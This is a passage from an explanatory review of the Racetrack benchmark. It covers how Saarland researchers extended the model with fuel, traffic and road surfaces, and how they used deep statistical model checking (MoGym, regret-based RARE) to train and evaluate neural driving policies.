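Racetrack is also small enough to check how many red cells are false alarms. There may be 10¹⁵ different runs from a cell, but many pass through the same states, and the simulation study had already used a model checker that goes through every state of Barto-big. A similar search could find every state the car can reach within 50 steps and show exactly which red cells are false alarms. Christakis and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so it is unclear whether the 94 cells on Barto-big that DeepSymbol left red under environment noise reflect faults in the network or limits of the analysis.

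## Richer models, training and other uses, 2020–2026

The simulations and proofs described so far all used the basic game, in which only the car moves. Baier and colleagues had begun adding features to the game by the time they wrote the position paper, and by 2025 members of the group had published versions with fuel, ice and traffic. They had also started to use DSMC during training to find the parts of a track where a network still drives badly.

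### Fuel, engines and road surfaces

The first richer version lets a researcher choose the car and the road. The tank limits how much fuel the car can use, and the engine sets its range of speeds and accelerations. Tarmac, sand and ice each have their own noise level, according to CPEC. A script generates the JANI model for each combination using Momba, a Python framework for building and analysing formal models. Baier and colleagues mention a 2020 study that evaluated these variants under several definitions of a suitable component.

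Fuel has to become part of the state, because a position and speed that are safe with a full tank may be hopeless with an empty one. A tank that holds 50 units can multiply the number of states by up to 51.

### Traffic and a limited view

In 2020 the group was also developing Lanechange, a driving problem on a multi-lane road. Other vehicles travel in the same direction at different speeds, and the car has to overtake the slow ones without crashing. It can sense only a certain area ahead, behind and to the sides. Lanechange would therefore cover two steps of the road map at once, but the position paper contains no results from it.

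Gros and colleagues give much more detail about a later traffic model, ProcGrid Traffic Gym (PGTG), which they built for the 2025 visualization study. A program assembles each map from tiles of 9 by 9 cells, such as bends, crossings and dead ends. Other cars keep to the right, move one cell per step and turn at random at junctions. Ice may send the car sliding in a random direction, sand may stop it, and a broken road may damage its tyres and limit it to one cell per step for the rest of the run.

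The network's input covers only a fixed-size window of the map, and every training episode takes place on a new map. Training begins on straight, empty roads and gradually adds traffic and bad surfaces. The trained network can drive on larger maps than any used in training, so it cannot have just memorised one track, as the earlier networks could have. However, a navigation program now chooses the streets, so the network no longer has to find its own route.

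Each additional car multiplies the number of states. In another study by members of the group, a benchmark with a few moving obstacles has about 30 billion states, while the largest Racetrack map has at most 299,008.

A single run is still easy to simulate in traffic, but it is harder to choose which runs to simulate. The 2020 heat maps give one probability per cell, for a car starting at rest. With traffic, the same cell belongs to a vast number of situations, depending on where the other cars are. Gros and colleagues call it "very unclear" how to extend the earlier displays to traffic. They also leave statistical model checking of PGTG to future work, so the group's most realistic driving model is one of its least thoroughly analysed. Their tool marks situations in which a collision will follow within three steps unless somebody changes speed, which helps an engineer find dangerous moments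 but does not give the probability of a crash.

By 2025, the group had published models covering four steps of the road map: limited resources, varying surfaces, traffic and a restricted view. The 2022 study of finer grids arguably covers a fifth. PGTG also partly covers incomplete information, since its networks receive no data about cars outside their window. No published version combines all of these.

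The evidence for continuous dynamics is the weakest. CPEC lists continuous dynamics, planes and drones among the extensions already made, but the project site's page on Racetrack variants describes none of them, nor any version with traffic. CPEC also announced that the work would continue in its second funding period, and it did. However, Gros and colleagues released their 2025 tool through Zenodo, a public archive, so new versions may no longer appear on the project site.

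### Searching for avoidable crashes

When there are too many situations to map, an engineer can search for bad ones instead. Baier and colleagues had begun to adapt fuzzing, a software-testing technique that runs a program on many varied inputs to try to make it fail. Here the inputs are traffic situations, and they search for ones that are safe in themselves but in which the network causes an accident.

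The first condition is harder to check. A car moving at three cells per step, with two free cells before an obstacle and no room to swerve, will crash whatever the network does, so the crash is not evidence of a fault in the network. With ten free cells, a good driver could stop, so a crash would be the network's fault. On a small Racetrack map, value iteration can distinguish the two cases. Models of real traffic are usually too large for value iteration, so a tester needs other evidence that a better driver would have avoided the crash.

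The position paper reports no results for this search. In 2025 Gros and colleagues wrote that they hoped to add analyses to their viewer, including methods that test whether a failure was avoidable.

### Training on the model itself

The group's first DSMC program worked only for specific networks and purposes. In 2022 the group released MoGym, which trains and checks networks on any MDP written in JANI. MoGym gives the MDP the interface of OpenAI Gym, a standard way of connecting learning algorithms to the problems they train on. The algorithm sends an action and gets back an observation and a reward.

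The user chooses which automaton in the model the network will control, then specifies a goal and what the network must avoid before reaching it. At each decision, MoGym passes the values of the model's variables to the network, maps the network's output to an edge of the automaton, and samples the outcome using the model's probabilities. According to Momba's documentation, the default reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for a dead end or an unavailable action, and 0 for every other step. DSMC then tests the trained network on the same model, so training and testing follow the same rules.

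MoGym makes any choices left to other automata in the model at random. If the model leaves open whether another car brakes, the estimate is based on that car braking half the time, so it is of little use for predicting what happens with a driver who never brakes.

The group tried MoGym on Racetrack and three standard models from the verification community. On Racetrack, training took about 22 minutes on a laptop, and the best network reached the goal with a probability of 97.30%, compared with 99.99% for the best possible driver. The group saved the network after every 1,000 episodes. Late in training, the average return was fairly steady, but some saved networks were close to optimal while others reached the goal only about 20% of the time.

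On a model of a car driving through a city with traffic lights, the best network scored 86.57%, slightly above the optimum of 86.45% but well within the simulation's margin of error. On the other two models, a set of lifts and a communication protocol, the networks sometimes reached the goal during training but did not learn to do so reliably. The group suspected that these models offer too many actions. MoGym can therefore load far more models than its standard learning method can solve.

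Outside researchers can repeat these experiments, since *Artifact for the Tool Paper “MoGym”* includes the trained networks, the models and additional tracks. The artifact also supplies the modified version of the Modest Toolset that DSMC in MoGym needs, and describes this version's integration into the official release as planned. The toolset, a collection of model checkers, is not open source.

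### Why training misses the real objective

In *Tracking the Race Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Gros, Höller, Hoffmann and Wolf trained some networks to copy a planner that always finds the fastest route, and others by trial and error. The networks that copied the planner took more risks. The fastest route passes very close to the walls, so a network that copies it slightly wrong hits the wall. The networks that learned by trial and error avoided states in which a small mistake causes a crash.

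Trial and error has a different weakness, because it maximises discounted reward instead of the probability of reaching the goal. In *Deep Statistical Model Refinement* (2020), a master's thesis at Saarland University, Meerkamp tried to fix this on the smallest of the standard maps by giving one point for reaching the goal, nothing for anything else, and no discount for delay. The network learned to drive reasonably well and then lost the ability within a few thousand episodes. Without a discount, states near the goal are worth hardly more than states further away, so small errors in the network's predictions decide where the car goes. One car started a single cell from the goal and drove away from it. Meerkamp tried three rules to stop cars from going round in circles, but none solved the problem.

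### Sending the car back to its weak spots

Meerkamp therefore kept the usual rewards and used DSMC to decide where the network should practise. After some ordinary training, the procedure estimates the goal probability g(p) from every cell p, trains for 1,000 more episodes, and repeats. Each episode starts at cell p with probability

(1 − g(p)) / Σ (1 − g(q)),

where the sum runs over all possible starting cells q. A cell with a goal probability of 0.5 therefore gets five times as many starts as one with 0.9.

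Deep Q-learning stores past moves and trains the network on random samples of them. A second version also samples more often from drives that began in weak spots.

Repeated analysis is slow. Meerkamp accepted a margin of error of 0.05, which needs 738 runs per cell instead of the 18,445 needed for a margin of 0.01. Even so, each analysis on the Maze map took about 230 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for the 1,000 training episodes that followed.

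The table compares the results of ordinary training and the first version, averaged over ten training runs. The hard regions are parts of each map that Meerkamp singled out as difficult or interesting.

| Map | Noise | Whole map: ordinary | Whole map: extra starts | Hard regions: ordinary | Hard regions: extra starts | Hard regions: best possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barto-big | 50% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.3% | 90.8% | 97.1% |
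| Ring | 50% | 93.2% | 93.4% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| Narrow Alley | 10% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 32.9% | 74.1% | 79.8% |
| River | 50% | 82.0% | 84.7% | 46.1% | 58.1% | 89.2% |
| Maze | 10% | 87.1% | 93.0% | 59.8% | 86.5% | 96.0% |

The second version stayed within about two percentage points of these results. On Barto-small, the smallest map, the whole-map average rose from 92.67% to 92.83%.

The large gains all come from the last three maps, which Meerkamp designed after seeing little difference on Barto-small. These maps contain narrow passages and dead ends that an agent rarely visits in ordinary training. The results are good evidence that extra practice helps when a map has small, difficult regions, but they do not show how common such regions are in problems that weren't designed to include them.

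The group developed the two versions further in *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), which first appeared as a conference paper in 2021. Each network trained for 110,000 episodes in total. The first 10,000 were ordinary, and then the group evaluated the network every 10,000 episodes. Compared with standard deep Q-learning, the evaluations cut the variation in return between different parts of a map by up to about 40%. The average goal probability rose on River and Maze but not on Barto-big. The group also tried an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. With this method, the evaluations helped on Barto-big but not on River, and the resulting networks were much worse than those from Q-learning.

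Two features of the experiments favour the new methods. All networks had the same number of training episodes, but the new methods also used simulations for their evaluations, and ordinary training received no extra episodes to compensate. The group also reported the best result from several training runs, which shows what a method can achieve rather than what to expect from a single run.

### Practising only where improvement is possible

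A network can have a low goal probability even when it drives almost as well as possible. To get out of the middle of Narrow Alley, the car must brake successfully five times. At 10% noise, even the best driver manages this with a probability of only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A network that already achieves 58% there can improve by only about one percentage point, but Meerkamp's formula gives the cell a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.20 for an easy cell where the network achieves 80% and could achieve 100%.

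Regret, the gap between the best possible result and the network's own, would be a better measure. In this example the regret is 0.01 for the first cell and 0.20 for the second. Meerkamp recognized this but pointed out that the best possible result is usually unknown, and that anyone who could compute it would not need the method.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) estimate the gap instead. Their method, RARE, takes the best result that DSMC has recorded for similar states and subtracts the current result. If there is no earlier result, it assumes that success is possible, which directs training to those states. The estimate can be too low where the network has always performed badly, because the best recorded result is then poor as well. A minimum priority keeps such states in training.

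RARE also stores states the car has visited and starts new episodes from them, so it works when every real drive begins on the same line. The earlier methods needed a problem with many possible starting points. The stored states include the car's speed, so the network can be trained to recover from a fast approach as well as to start from rest.

On one map, the RARE network reached the goal from the starting line with a probability of 0.74. Go-Explore, an existing method that also returns to stored states but chooses them by how rarely it has seen them, achieved 0.65, and standard deep Q-learning 0.5. On three other maps, RARE did better than its competitors on the two harder ones and about the same as most of them on the third, River. These averages leave out training runs in which the car never found the goal, so they overstate how well any of the methods works in a single training run.

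In a Saarland University thesis that builds on RARE, Scherer (2025) notes that RARE had been shown to be effective only in discrete settings. The training methods, like verification, had not yet been extended to continuous driving.

### Other ways of checking a policy, and who uses this one

Exhaustive model checking can also assess a trained network, and it gives an exact probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) uses the model checker Storm to do this for several small games. The full model of one game, Avoidance, has 15,625 states. Under a network that always makes the same choice in a given state, only 625 of these are reachable, and the check takes 1.5 seconds. A network that chooses partly at random leaves all 15,625 reachable, and the check takes about 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the model.

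An engineer with a deterministic network and a modest model may therefore not need simulation. DSMC is most useful when even the states the network can reach are too many to list. Both approaches need a formal model.

Other researchers have noticed DSMC, but there is less evidence that they have used it. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* and *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a survey of ways to approve systems that contain machine learning, both describe the method and its Racetrack experiments but do not test it. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling (extended version)* (2025) cites Gardner's column and the group's journal article on DSMC, but the citations alone do not show that anyone ran the benchmark.

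The studies that clearly ran DSMC on Racetrack, from Meerkamp's thesis to RARE, all came from Saarland University. Baier and colleagues wanted a common benchmark on which different groups could compare results. The Saarland training studies use some of the same maps, such as River and Maze, but the later ones compare their methods with existing algorithms such as deep Q-learning, not with the group's earlier methods.
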